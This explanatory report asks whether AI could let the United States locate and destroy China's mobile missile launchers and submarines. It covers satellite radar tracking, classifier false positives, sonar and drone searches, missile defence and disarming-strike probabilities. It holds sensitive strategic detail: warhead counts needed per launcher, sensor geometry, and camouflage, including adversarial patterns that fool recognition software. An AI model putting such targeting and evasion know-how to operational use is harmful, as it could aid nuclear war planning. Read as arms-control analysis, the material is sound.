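Radar satellites work at night and through cloud. Synthetic aperture radar produces still images by combining echoes collected along a stretch of the satellite's orbit, which gives it the sharpness of a much larger antenna. Another radar mode, ground moving target indication, detects moving vehicles by the small frequency shift their motion causes in the echo. Other satellites pick up radio signals, and several together can locate a transmitter.

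Machine learning helps most with recognising objects in images. China covers about ten million square kilometres, and an analyst who spent one minute on each would need 19 years of nonstop work to search the country once. A trained classifier can search the same images far faster if it has enough computers, and it can compare each image with an earlier one to find what has moved. In 2026, engineers at Pohang University of Science and Technology in South Korea published a method that does this with radar images. It can detect the movement of single vehicles and beat earlier methods on most of the test datasets.

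Software can then direct, or "cue", another sensor to the suspicious spot. If the second sensor confirms that a missile launcher is there, the attacker tries to keep "custody" of it, which means knowing at every moment that the truck it is watching is the one already identified.

| Step | What machine learning can speed up | What else limits the step |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Choosing where to point the sensors | Number of satellites, cloud, darkness, terrain |
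| Recognition | Searching images and finding changes | Image resolution, shortage of examples, decoys |
| Cueing | Requesting a second look | Whether another satellite is in range |
| Custody | Predicting routes, matching a truck with earlier sightings | Gaps between passes, traffic, tunnels |
| Passing on the location | Sending updates to commanders | Flight time, and whether the weapon can change course |

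### How quickly a sighting goes out of date

The area in which a moving launcher could be grows with the square of the time between its last sighting and the warhead's arrival. If that time is 30 minutes, a launcher driving at 40 km/h could be anywhere within 20 km of where it was last seen, a circle of about 1,260 square kilometres. If it is five minutes, the circle is about 35 square kilometres.

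An attacker can try to destroy everything in the circle with a barrage of nuclear warheads. In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (2007), Li Bin, an arms control specialist at Tsinghua University, calculated how many it would take. Li puts the lethal radius of a 100-kiloton warhead at 2.875 km against a typical mobile missile. Allowing for overlap, one warhead covers about 16.5 square kilometres, or 5.75 km of a single road. The table applies those figures to the launcher moving at 40 km/h.

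| Age of the sighting at impact | Area the launcher could be in | Warheads to cover the area | Warheads if it must stay on one road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 35 km² | 2 or 3 | 2 |
| 14 minutes | 274 km² | 16 or 17 | 4 |
| 30 minutes | 1,257 km² | 76 | 7 |

Li used 14 minutes because a submarine-launched missile takes about that long to fly 4,000 km. Fetter and Sankaran reach similar totals. They estimate that an attacker would need up to a dozen warheads to destroy a launcher confined to one road, and at least several dozen for one that can choose between roads or drive off them.

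Faster software does little to shorten the flight time. If it cut image analysis from ten minutes to one, a missile that flies for 30 minutes would arrive 31 minutes after the sighting instead of 40. The search area would shrink by about 40 per cent, which is useful, but more than 1,300 square kilometres would remain.

An attacker could do much better by sending new coordinates to the missile in flight. The United States has never equipped its nuclear missiles to receive them, because an enemy might jam the communications link or use it to divert the warhead. Ballistic missile warheads also can't manoeuvre once the missile releases them, about ten minutes after launch. Cruise missiles can manoeuvre but would take hours to reach targets deep inside China. The five-minute row of the table therefore describes a weapon that the United States would have to build, or an aircraft or drone already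 close to the launcher that has survived China's air defences.

### One launcher among a million vehicles

Suppose a classifier checks a million ordinary vehicles and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of them, or 1,000. If there are also 100 real launchers and it finds 90, only about 8 per cent of the 1,090 flagged vehicles would be launchers. An attacker might fire seven warheads at each flagged vehicle, the number needed if it has had half an hour to move along a single road. That would take about 7,600 warheads, roughly twice the whole US stockpile.

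Fetter and Sankaran give a harsher example, in which an error rate of 0.01 per cent produces about 100 false targets for every real one. The example assumes about a million other vehicles for each launcher. An attacker who already knew which valley a launcher was in would have far fewer vehicles to check.

Cueing a second sensor to check the first one's detections removes most of the false targets. If the second sensor has the same error rates and its errors are independent, about one false target remains alongside 81 real ones. But the second check also discards nine real launchers, and an attacker who hopes to prevent retaliation can't miss many. The errors may also not be independent, because a lorry that looks like a launcher, or a Chinese decoy, could fool both sensors.

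The US military has worked for years on using AI to recognize targets. Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, used algorithms to find targets in drone footage from Iraq and Syria. In 2018 Reuters reported on secret Pentagon research into using AI to anticipate North Korean missile launches and track the launchers.

In a US Air Force experiment that Defense One reported in 2021, developers trained a recognition program on data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at a slanting angle. They then tested it on data from a sensor that tracked several missiles from almost directly above. The program was right about 25 per cent of the time but reported a success rate of 90 per cent. Image recognition has improved much since then, so the 25 per cent figure is a poor guide to current software. The false confidence is still a concern, because American developers can train on peacetime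 images of Chinese launchers but have no wartime ones.

Some distinctions may be impossible to draw from an image. If nuclear and conventional DF-26 launchers look the same from outside, an American commander couldn't tell them apart even with a perfect classifier.

### Can a radar satellite follow a truck?

Li tested whether 21 radar satellites could maintain custody of mobile launchers. At the time, the United States planned to start fielding the satellites in 2015. They would have orbited about 1,000 km up, and each would have been able to detect an ordinary military truck 2,800 km away. Li assumed peacetime, launchers moving at 20 km/h, and weather that blocked cameras. The United States never built the system, but the geometry would be the same for any radar in a similar orbit.

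Buildings and hills hide a launcher from a satellite that is low in the sky. Li calculated that to detect a launcher beside a row of three-storey buildings, a satellite would have to be at least 51 degrees above the horizon. But the satellite radar's moving-target mode stops working above 70 degrees, because the echo from the ground becomes too strong. That leaves less than a quarter of the possible viewing angles. The radar would have almost no chance of detecting a launcher on a road with trees on both sides, because its signal doesn't pass through leaves at that wavelength.

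Moving-target radar also measures only motion towards or away from the satellite, so it loses a truck that stops or drives across its line of sight. Li found that a launcher driving across the line of sight could vanish for 36 to 100 seconds, long enough to travel 200 to 560 metres. The radar would soon find it again on an empty road, but if it had turned at a busy junction, the tracker might pick up the wrong truck.

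China could also build a box with flat, slightly tilted sides around the truck, so that most of the radar energy bounces away from the satellite. For the same coverage, the United States would need 50 satellites if the box cut the reflection to a fifth, 200 if it cut the reflection to a fiftieth, and more than 2,100 at Li's theoretical limit of a thousandth. A real truck has wheels, gaps and mud, so it would probably reflect more than this limit.

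Machine learning could repair some of these breaks. Software could learn launchers' usual routes and match a truck's size and speed before and after a junction. But it can't recover a view that a hill has blocked, and small failures add up. In Li's system, a new satellite takes over about every 13 minutes, or roughly 110 times a day. Even if each handover worked 99 per cent of the time, the chance of following one launcher without a break for a whole day would be about 33 per cent.

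### What cheaper satellites change

Li thought hundreds of radar satellites would cost too much, and cost estimates at the time supported this. In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a 21-satellite military radar system would cost $33–46 billion to design and build, and about the same again to operate for 20 years. According to Fetter and Sankaran, this system could have imaged a given area at 1-metre resolution only 20 to 40 per cent of the time. Raising that to 75 per cent would have required 88 satellites, with each additional satellite costing about $1 billion.

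The Finnish company ICEYE has since launched 18 radar satellites that cost $5–10 million each and can show details as small as a quarter of a metre. Each can survey only about a hundredth of the area per orbit that one of the large satellites would have covered. Matching 21 large satellites would therefore take about 2,100 small ones, which would cost $10–21 billion at ICEYE's prices, excluding launch and operation. That is less than the old design would have cost, and a constellation of this size is now plausible, since SpaceX had more than 5,800 Starlink communications satellites working by April 2024.

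Cost is therefore the weakest part of Li's argument. A satellite can still cover an area without being able to track a slow truck across it. The satellite moves so fast that its own motion shifts the frequency of the radar echo far more than the truck's motion does, so the radar has to pick out the truck's tiny shift from the much larger one.

In 1998 the United States started Discoverer II, a programme for 24 satellites that would track important vehicles "from birth to death", but Congress ended it in 2000 because of doubts about its cost and schedule. The Air Force relied on JSTARS radar aircraft to track moving vehicles until it retired the last of them in 2023. The Space Force is developing replacement satellites with the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites. Most details are secret, including how well the satellites can follow a slow vehicle in hilly country.

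China is also working to improve its military surveillance and targeting from space, and launched more than 400 satellites in about two years as part of that effort. The United States has no road-mobile intercontinental missiles for these satellites to find, so they would mainly threaten American ships and any bombers the Air Force dispersed to other airfields in a crisis.

AI might help a country find mobile missiles more by making satellites cheaper to design and build than by searching their images. In the 2026 essay *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale argues that the technology for a disarming strike is mostly known already but costs too much or takes too long to build. If AI automated most of the engineering, a country with a clear lead in AI might be able to field the satellites, missile defences and guidance systems within two to five years. Satellites and image analysis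 could then locate most dispersed launchers, though Pimpale adds that defenders can build tunnels and decoys relatively quickly.

The essay is a qualitative scenario set between 2032 and 2038. Its assumptions about software already look cautious, since the best AI models of late 2026 often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Factories, launch sites and test ranges take longer to speed up. Thousands of satellites would also be hard to hide from the country they were meant to watch.

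### How far the older studies apply to China today

Li's study also found that driving away would not save China's launchers if the United States knew where they were when it attacked. If a launcher traveled at 20 to 40 km/h and had 14 minutes to get away, the attacker would need between 2 and 16 warheads to destroy it. Li assumed that China would have about 20 launchers, so several hundred warheads would have had a strong chance of destroying them all.

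China now has about 132 launchers for road-mobile intercontinental missiles. Attacking all of them would take 264 warheads at 2 per launcher, or more than 2,100 at 16 per launcher, which exceeds the 1,770 the United States has deployed. Li's lower figure applies to slow trucks in areas with few roads, so Chinese commanders can considerably increase the number needed by changing the launchers' routes and speeds. Both totals assume that the United States knows where every launcher is just before attacking.

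The evidence that AI could find and track mobile missiles is better for North Korea than for China. In the longer article behind their 2017 brief, Lieber and Press mapped how much of North Korea's road network would be visible to sensors, and found its mobile missiles vulnerable. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, points out that Lieber and Press concede in a footnote that the result doesn't carry over directly to much larger countries such as Russia and China. China is about 80 times the size of North Korea. Ludvik thinks that Lieber and Press have identified a real trend, but that readers could easily overestimate how exposed mobile launchers are.

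Wu Riqiang, a Chinese scholar of nuclear strategy, doubts that China's retaliation was ever certain. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Wu (2020) used a simplified model of a nuclear exchange to test China's ability to retaliate against the Soviet Union in 1984 and the United States in 2000 and 2010, and found it "far from assured". Because China still considered its deterrent adequate, Wu infers that China sets a very low standard for effective deterrence. In *Certainty of Uncertainty*, Wu adds that the first-strike uncertainty China relies on has to be large enough to deter.

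Better tracking could therefore weaken China's deterrent without finding every launcher, if it made an American president confident enough that few would survive. Kristensen and colleagues judge that China's launchers and tunnels already ensure that no strike could prevent all retaliation. The two judgements can be reconciled. Wu's latest case is 2010, before China built its new silo fields and expanded its arsenal, and a country can be sure that some of its missiles would survive to retaliate without being sure that many would.

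### Hiding, jamming and deceiving

FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) treats mobile missiles and the hunt for them as systems that evolve together. An estimate of what satellites can find is therefore incomplete unless it includes how missile crews would respond.

An open-sided roof doesn't always hide what is under it. In December 2019 North Korea had an awning over the boat basin at its Sinpo naval base. 38 North's *SAR Imagery Reveals the Presence of Concealed Submarine* (2020) describes how a commercial radar satellite, 23.5 degrees above the horizon, could see under the awning from the side. A satellite at that angle couldn't see a launcher in Li's street, where the buildings block the view of any satellite below 51 degrees. Open-sided cover therefore works best where hills or buildings block the low angles.

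Tunnels hide missiles from every angle, but a missile has to come out before it can fire. In one Chinese exercise that Li cites, the crew took 27 minutes to prepare a launch. An attacker whose missile takes 14 minutes to arrive would have to find the launcher within its first 13 minutes in the open. Planet plans to raise its SkySat coverage to 30 passes a day, or one every 48 minutes, which would give about a 27 per cent chance of a pass during those 13 minutes. After allowing for cloud and darkness, the chance of a usable picture is about 8 per cent. This estimate already assumes instant recognition, so better software couldn't improve it, but more radar satellites could. Faster crews would reduce the chance further.

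Crews can also avoid revealing themselves through radio signals by sending messages in very short bursts, changing frequency constantly or using landlines. Total silence would be safest for the launcher but could leave it unable to receive an order to retaliate. Fetter and Sankaran suggest using generative AI to produce decoy transmissions that are hard to tell from real ones. They think a country could cheaply deploy hundreds of decoy transmitters for each real one.

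China could jam or attack the radar satellites. Chinese and Russian analysts have written about doing this to degrade the American ability to track mobile targets. Shooting down a few satellites would have crippled the 21-satellite system that Li studied, but would do much less damage to a constellation of hundreds, especially if the operator could quickly launch replacements.

A country can build decoy launchers to exploit the classifier's false positives, or it can disguise its real launchers as ordinary vehicles. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on an intercontinental missile that would travel in a vehicle outwardly identical to a common articulated lorry. Even the sharpest satellite images could not have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of others on Soviet roads. Li estimates that the DF-31 launcher is within China's normal width and weight limits for such lorries and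 only slightly over the length limit. A similar disguise seems feasible for China too, at least for its smaller missiles.

A defender can also fool the image-recognition software. Fetter and Sankaran stress that small changes to an image that fool one neural network often fool others, even ones with a different design. China could therefore train its own launcher detector, find patterns that fool it and paint them on its trucks, without seeing the American software. Researchers have proposed many ways to protect neural networks from such attacks, but a 2020 paper described attacks that defeated 13 of them. Most of these tests used digital images, so the patterns might not work on radar echoes from a muddy truck.

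In *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), RAND Corporation researcher Edward Geist argues that AI, which strategists often assume will reduce uncertainty in war, could also increase it, because a country can use AI to plan deceptions and confuse its opponent's sensors. Better AI on both sides would not necessarily make hidden missiles easier to find.

An attacker can respond to some of these countermeasures by combining different kinds of sensors. A decoy would then have to match a launcher's radar reflection, heat, radio traffic and movement as well as its appearance, and each added sensor makes a convincing decoy more expensive. Pimpale also argues that a country with better AI could defeat each new countermeasure faster than its rival could invent another.

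That advantage depends on having time to learn. During the Gulf War, Iraqi missiles broke up in flight and confused the US Patriot defence system, and engineers had to change its software eleven times before it worked against them. A long conventional war might give the United States similar chances to learn how Chinese crews hide. But China can keep its best deceptions out of peacetime exercises, and a disarming strike has to work the first time. Fetter and Sankaran conclude that a technically advanced and determined country can offset the threat, but they are unsure whether such a country would trust its countermeasures enough not to build more weapons.

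### Launchers in garrison and missiles in silos

An attacker who struck without warning in peacetime would not need to track launchers. Pimpale points out that China and Russia keep most of their mobile launchers in garrison until they raise the alert level. Satellites photographed these bases long ago, and one warhead could destroy all the launchers parked close together at a base. The launchers become hard to find only after they leave the base, so their survival depends on China recognising the danger and dispersing them in time.

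AI could help an attacker act before the launchers disperse. Watching known bases is much easier than searching a whole country. Suppose software checked 100 bases every hour and wrongly reported unusual activity 1 per cent of the time. It would raise 24 false alarms a day, which a small team could easily review. If the view was clear, commanders could learn within about an hour that crews were preparing to leave. Fetter and Sankaran warn that this knowledge could create pressure to strike before the launchers dispersed, if leaders already believed that war was imminent. This seems the closest to practical of all the uses of AI against mobile missiles, because it needs neither unbroken tracking nor thousands of satellites.

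Li preferred that China occasionally move a few launchers in peacetime, without their warheads, and hide them at new sites. Departures would then be less alarming, and some launchers would always be away from their bases. Li worried that exaggerated American claims about tracking could instead lead China to put warheads on missiles that move around the country. Frequent moves would also give American software more examples to learn from, a drawback that mattered less in 2007.

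Unlike mobile missiles, silos rely on concrete instead of concealment, and more accurate missiles have greatly reduced the protection that concrete gives. Lieber and Press estimate that a warhead from a US submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance by 2017. Most of that increase came from better guidance.

AI might reveal which silos hold missiles. The Pentagon believes that only about a third of the silos in China's new fields are loaded. If so, an attacker who could identify the loaded ones would have far fewer targets to hit. Software could search years of images for the convoys that deliver missiles. China could respond by sending identical convoys to its empty silos.

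## Submarines, missile defence and the odds of a disarming strike

Missile trucks and missile submarines both survive by hiding, but seawater hides submarines from most of the sensors that threaten trucks. Radar barely penetrates it, and even the most penetrating light fades within a few hundred metres. Sound travels much further, so navies search for submarines mainly by listening. The United States relies more on submarines than China does, but it is better at hunting them, so China's six missile submarines face the greater danger today.

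### Listening for submarines

Passive sonar uses underwater microphones to pick up the sound of a submarine's machinery and propeller. During the Cold War, the US Navy laid microphones on the seabed between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, where Soviet submarines had to pass to reach the open Atlantic. Pimpale quotes a commander of the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, who said of Soviet missile submarines that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were".

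Submarines have since become much quieter. According to Stefanick's *Undersea nuclear forces* (2025), the range of passive sonar appears to be shrinking for all submarines, despite better sensors and software. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic. In simulations in *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024), climate change also shortens the range at which sonar can detect a submarine in most areas.

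Machine learning can help find submarines by recognising the faint, steady tones of a pump or propeller shaft among the sounds of ships, waves and whales. If sound spreads evenly in all directions, its power falls with the square of the distance, so software that could recognise a signal a quarter as powerful would double the detection range. If the submarine then cut its noise to a quarter, the range would return to what it was. Real seas bend and channel sound, which changes these figures, but the software would still have to improve as submarines became quieter to keep the same range.

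Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, examines quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI-assisted passive sonar. Sanchez finds that AI-assisted passive sonar is the only emerging technology that can improve submarine detection, and calls the advance "evolutionary rather than revolutionary". Sanchez considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades.

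False alarms also limit the software. Stefanick points out that searching a large, noisy ocean means deciding thousands or millions of times an hour whether a sound is a target. At a million decisions an hour, a program that was wrong only once in a million times would still report 24 nonexistent submarines a day, more than the 20 missile submarines China and the United States have between them.

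Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and listens for the echo, so it can detect even a silent submarine. Pimpale puts the range of the most powerful low-frequency systems at roughly 50 to 100 km. But a submarine can usually hear the pulse from much further away than the searcher can hear the echo, which gives it time to leave. Hull coatings also absorb some of the sound.

### Magnetism, wakes and lasers

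A submarine's steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field. The distortion weakens with the cube of the distance, so detecting it from ten times further away takes a sensor a thousand times more sensitive. Ordinary magnetic detectors work at a few hundred metres. Pimpale reports that in 2017 China developed a superconducting detector that could detect a submarine from 6 km. Even with that range, a searcher would need to know roughly where the submarine was.

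AI could separate a submarine's magnetic signal from natural variations, but the published work is at an early stage. When AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, interviewed one team developing such a system for the US Navy, the team had tested it only on simulated submarines and had not yet flown its sensor over open water.

A moving submarine also disturbs the water above it, and radar satellites can sometimes detect the resulting pattern on the surface. This works best when the submarine is shallow or fast, but missile submarines on patrol are usually deep and slow. Stefanick found no evidence that radar could reliably find and track them in the open ocean.

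Lasers can detect even a stationary submarine. Pimpale gives a depth limit of about 200 metres and says China is developing a system that could reach 500. That system would have to detect echoes more than 100,000 times weaker than those from 200 metres, because blue-green light loses about 2 per cent of its strength per metre even in very clear ocean water. Clouds also block the laser, and they often cover the Yellow Sea, where some Chinese submarines operate. An attacker waiting for clear skies would need them over every submarine at once.

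### How many underwater drones a search would take

Uncrewed underwater vehicles could carry these sensors closer to their targets. Horowitz (2026) told a US congressional commission that China's vehicles range from small ones to sizes no other country has attempted. One prototype, the 25-foot Haishen 6000, can dive to 6,000 metres. The Jamestown Foundation reports that some Chinese analysts want to use large numbers of cheap vehicles to watch the narrow passages submarines must cross. Others doubt that any navy could deploy enough of them.

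A rough calculation supports the doubters about American submarines. A drone that travels at 10 km/h and detects any submarine within 10 km would search a strip 20 km wide, covering 4,800 square kilometres a day. US submarines have access to tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean. A thousand such drones would need just over six days to sweep 30 million square kilometres once.

The submarine is also moving, so it can drift into water that a drone has already searched. If its movements are random, the chance of having found it after time t is

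1 − e^(−t/T),

where T is the time for one full sweep. That gives 63 per cent after one sweep and 95 per cent after three, or about 19 days. If ten submarines were at sea, the chance of having found all of them by then would be about 60 per cent, and drones would have to follow each one from the moment they found it. Software that doubled the detection range would halve the search time, but most underwater drones cannot stay at sea for long or report back without giving themselves away.

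The Yellow Sea covers only about 400,000 square kilometres. By the same calculation, a hundred drones could sweep it in less than a day if China did not interfere with them.

### Chinese and American submarines

China relies on keeping American attack submarines away from its own. Chinese submarines have to leave from ports near US allies, where American forces can watch for them, so the Chinese navy seems to keep them in protected areas close to home, known as bastions. These probably include parts of the South China Sea and the Yellow Sea. Aircraft, ships, mines and seabed sensors can all make a bastion dangerous for American attack submarines. The US Navy also has fewer of these submarines than it used to, with 50 in total in 2022 compared with 96 in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985.

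The noise level of Chinese submarines is uncertain. In 2009, US naval intelligence rated China's Jin-class missile submarines as easier to detect than Russia's Akula attack submarines, but one Chinese source from around that time claimed the Jin class was as quiet as the American Los Angeles class. China has since improved the design. In 2018, a retired US naval intelligence officer told Congress that Chinese missile submarines were not loud enough for the US navy to be highly certain of finding them when a crisis began. Stefanick expects newer ones to be quieter.

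A conventional war could endanger China's missile submarines even if the United States did not intend to attack Chinese nuclear forces. American crews hunting Chinese attack submarines would be searching the same waters and might sink a missile submarine by mistake.

US missile submarines are probably the quietest in the world, and they patrol alone in the open ocean. Chinese articles have claimed that an AI-assisted system could cut an enemy submarine's chance of survival to 5 per cent. Asia Times cites two analysts at the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, who replied that this would take several layers of connected sensors and presumably a lot of data on how the target sounds. China would have trouble placing such sensors across the Pacific, and it would have trouble recording US submarines because it can rarely find them.

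Some scientists expect the submarines to lose their advantage eventually. Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, in *Transparent Oceans?*, a study from the Australian National University, warn that the task of avoiding detection may become "insuperable". Stefanick disagrees, at least about the next 20 years, because the sensors and drones used to find submarines are easier to use near home. China could use them to detect American submarines entering a bastion long before it could monitor a whole ocean.

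### Missile defence as a second filter

Any weapons that survived a first strike would still have to get past the attacker's interceptors. The US has 44 ground-based interceptors against intercontinental missiles, and Pimpale puts their success rate at 55 per cent. If each shot succeeds or fails independently, firing four at one warhead stops it about 96 per cent of the time. At four interceptors per target, the system could engage 11 objects. But cheap balloon decoys can travel alongside warheads for most of the flight, because there is no air in space to slow the lighter balloons more than the warheads.

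Machine learning could help missile defences tell warheads from decoys, a task called discrimination, by combining small differences in temperature, shape and motion. Suppose five warheads arrive with 50 decoys. If the software recognises 95 per cent of the warheads and mistakes 10 per cent of the decoys for warheads, it will flag about ten objects, few enough to engage. The chance of stopping all five warheads would be about 63 per cent. Without discrimination, the system would face 55 targets and run out of interceptors.

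The software would face the same shortage of examples as a warning system, since China doesn't publish what its decoys look like. Lamb and Grego (2026), in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, add that the United States has spent more than $500 billion on missile defences over about seven decades but has not yet shown that any of them could stop even one intercontinental missile under the conditions of a nuclear attack.

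### Golden Dome in late 2026

President Trump's order of January 2025 called for a defence against every kind of missile attack, including those from China and Russia. In September 2026 General Michael Guetlein, who runs the Golden Dome programme, described a narrower priority. The programme would first defend against attacks by smaller nuclear powers and against "coercive decapitation", meaning a surprise strike on US leaders, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). The Pentagon plans to connect existing defences by 2028 and add newer technology, such as directed-energy weapons, by 2035.

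Much of the work on Golden Dome so far has been on software. The first two large tests checked the command system and the links that pass data from sensors to weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). Officials said the system did well but published few details and did not say how much of it uses machine learning.

The most ambitious part would put interceptors in orbit, where they could hit a missile while its engines were still burning, before it released any decoys. In August Guetlein announced that 12 contractors had passed ground tests of components. Flight tests are due to start in 2027.

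An interceptor in low orbit circles the Earth about every 90 minutes, so it is rarely close enough to a launch site when a missile takes off. *There's Not Enough Money in the World for Trump's Golden Dome* (Wilkins, 2026) cites an American Physical Society estimate that stopping a single modern solid-fuel missile could take at least 1,600 interceptors in orbit. AI could make the interceptors cheaper to design, but it can't keep them above China. Pimpale imagines a constellation of about 100,000 interceptors. By the society's figure, these could stop roughly 60 missiles launched together from one area. China has 475 launchers for intercontinental missiles, so the constellation would matter little against a full Chinese attack but a great deal against the few missiles left after a successful US first strike.

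Guetlein puts the cost of Golden Dome at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office estimated $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a system that does everything Trump's order calls for. The two figures cover different periods and probably different systems, and the Pentagon has refused to brief the budget office on Golden Dome's design.

Congress provided nearly $25 billion for Golden Dome in 2025, but funding for 2027 is uncertain. The Pentagon asked for $17.1 billion through a special budget bill that the Senate majority leader considers unlikely to pass. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reports that Senate appropriators have proposed adding $9.4 billion through the ordinary budget.

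China was preparing for American missile defences long before Golden Dome, and the glide vehicle it tested in 2021 could approach from directions those defences cover poorly. The Jamestown Foundation reports that Chinese analysts expect AI-assisted American targeting to push China further towards mobile missiles and weapons that can penetrate defences. China can also put several warheads on each missile. Lamb and Grego cite an estimate that even a limited Chinese or Russian strike could involve a dozen missiles carrying 60 warheads between them, too many for the present system even without decoys.

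### An illustrative sum for the whole force

Suppose a country has 100 launchers, each with one single-warhead missile, and an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each launcher. These hypothetical numbers favour the attacker. On average, five launchers would survive. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that none survives is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6 per cent.

If interceptors stop 80 per cent of the missiles that survive the strike, each missile has a 5 per cent chance of surviving and then a 20 per cent chance of getting through, or 1 per cent overall. The chance that none of the 100 arrives is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. That is about 60 times the chance without missile defence, even though the same interceptors would be nearly useless against the original 100 missiles.

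The assumption of independence matters as much as the percentages. A single flaw in the tracking software could save many launchers at once, and a broken communications link could prevent all the survivors from receiving the launch order. The table adds such shared failures to the example with interceptors.

| Assumption | Warheads arriving, on average | Chance that none arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 100 launchers, independent outcomes, no interceptors | 5 | 0.6% |
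| The same, with interceptors that stop 80% | 1 | 37% |
| Plus a 10% chance of a tracking flaw that lets half the launchers survive | 1.9 | 33% |
| Instead, a 10% chance that launch orders reach no survivors | 0.9 | 43% |
| Instead, the 100 missiles are on five submarines, each with a 95% chance of being sunk | 1 | 77% |

The tracking flaw only slightly lowers the chance of complete success, but when it occurs the outcome is much worse, because about ten warheads arrive. An attacker who had never tested the whole system against a real opponent could not know how likely such a flaw was.

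In the bottom row, the average number of arriving warheads is the same as with separate launchers, but the attacker is twice as likely to succeed completely. All the missiles on a submarine survive or sink together, so the attacker has to succeed only five times. Submarines suit nuclear weapons because each is extremely hard to find. If an opponent could find them as easily as the 95 per cent in this example implies, putting so many missiles on so few vessels would become a weakness.

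How bad a failed strike would be also depends on how much retaliation a leader would accept. Mao thought four warheads sufficient. If the launchers are separate and the interceptors work as expected, the chance that at least four warheads arrive is only about 2 per cent. But the chance that at least one arrives is 63 per cent, and one could destroy much of a large city.

### Why some analysts expect retaliation to remain possible

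*The End of MAD?* (Glaser 2025) introduces a set of journal articles on whether new technology could let major powers undermine each other's ability to retaliate. MAD, or mutual assured destruction, is the condition in which each side could devastate the other even after suffering a first strike. Overall, the articles suggest that American prospects of limiting the damage from retaliation are "poor and declining". Stefanick's article is one of them, so Glaser's conclusion partly summarises Stefanick's and is not independent support for it.

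Glaser argues that a large arsenal can lose most of its weapons and still deter, because tens of warheads, or the low hundreds, could do catastrophic and perhaps society-destroying damage. An attacker has to defeat missile trucks, submarines, silos and command links in the same few minutes, because the defender needs only one of them to survive.

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, reach a similar conclusion in an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice. They stress that the defender will respond, and can jam sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Lalwani also asks whether a president would believe an AI system that claimed to know with certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. Given the stakes, a president would presumably want proof, which nobody could provide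 without attacking.

Winter-Levy accepts that an attacker might sometimes have a temporary advantage, as the United States did when it could track Soviet submarines. Lalwani adds that very fast AI progress "could really change the calculus".

### Pimpale's argument for a disarming strike

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) examines that possibility. Like Pimpale's earlier essay, it treats cost as the main obstacle to a disarming strike. If an interceptor costs $10 million and the missile it stops costs $1 million, the target country can add missiles more cheaply than the attacker can add interceptors. If AI cut the price of the attacker's interceptors to $100,000 while the target still paid $1 million per missile, the attacker could outbuild the target. It could then also afford enough satellites and underwater drones to find submarines. Pimpale expects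 AI to be capable of this by the mid-2030s.

Pimpale supports the forecast with the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development made up 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration and sales another 21 to 22 per cent. AI could do much of this work, but even if it did all of it for free, 31 to 51 per cent of the costs would remain, so prices would fall by half to two-thirds. The predicted tenfold fall would also require production costs to drop by roughly 70 to 80 per cent. Pimpale argues that this is possible because the price of components includes design and testing too. One satellite instrument that can sell for more than $100,000 may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. But a tenfold fall would only bring the $10 million interceptor down to the price of the missile, and the interceptor example needs a larger fall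 than that.

The size of the US lead in AI may matter more than the savings. Pimpale estimates that the United States is about seven months ahead of China, but would need two to five years to build the weapons. If the lead stayed at seven months, China would have equally good AI long before the United States finished building, and could use it to make its own missiles and decoys more cheaply. The scenario therefore depends on the lead growing, which Pimpale thinks could happen because better AI helps to develop the next generation of AI.

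The two sides also disagree about whether a defender could adapt in time. Pimpale expects even AI-assisted engineers to need five to seven years for a new submarine, but thinks an attacker could learn to find the existing ones in two to four years. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, written at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) worry similarly about American forces. The first submarine of the Columbia class, which will replace the present fleet, is expected to take from 2020 to 2031 to build, and even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. They suggest preparing a wider variety of weapons that do not share weaknesses, but admit that this could start an arms race.

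However, a defender can keep more of its existing submarines at sea, change their patrol areas, and deploy decoys and jammers that AI would help it design, all without waiting for a new submarine. Stefanick's analysis suggests that these measures would work especially well in waters close to home. They might not work against an unforeseen detection method, which Winter-Levy concedes AI could invent.

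To adapt, China would also have to notice the danger. Pimpale considers a surprise attack in peacetime the most feasible kind of disarming strike, because the trucks would be in garrison and only a few submarines would be at sea. But the attack would take months of coordinated preparation, and Pimpale calls that coordination by far the biggest uncertainty in preventing a launch on warning. If China noticed the preparations, it could disperse its trucks and send its submarines to sea.

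## AI decision aids and the people who rely on them

If China sent its missile trucks out of their garrisons in a crisis, the US president would learn of it from a briefing that software had probably helped to prepare. Chinese leaders could learn of American bombers moving to other airfields in the same way. A decision aid can change what leaders believe before they decide how to respond, though there is no public evidence that either government would let a machine make that decision.

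### Describing, predicting and recommending

SIPRI's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Chernavskikh and Palayer, 2025) divides the functions of decision aids into descriptive, predictive and prescriptive. A descriptive system might put every detected launcher on one map, a predictive one might estimate whether the launchers are about to fire, and a prescriptive one might recommend a response. One product can do all three, and its user may not notice which outputs are descriptions and which are predictions.

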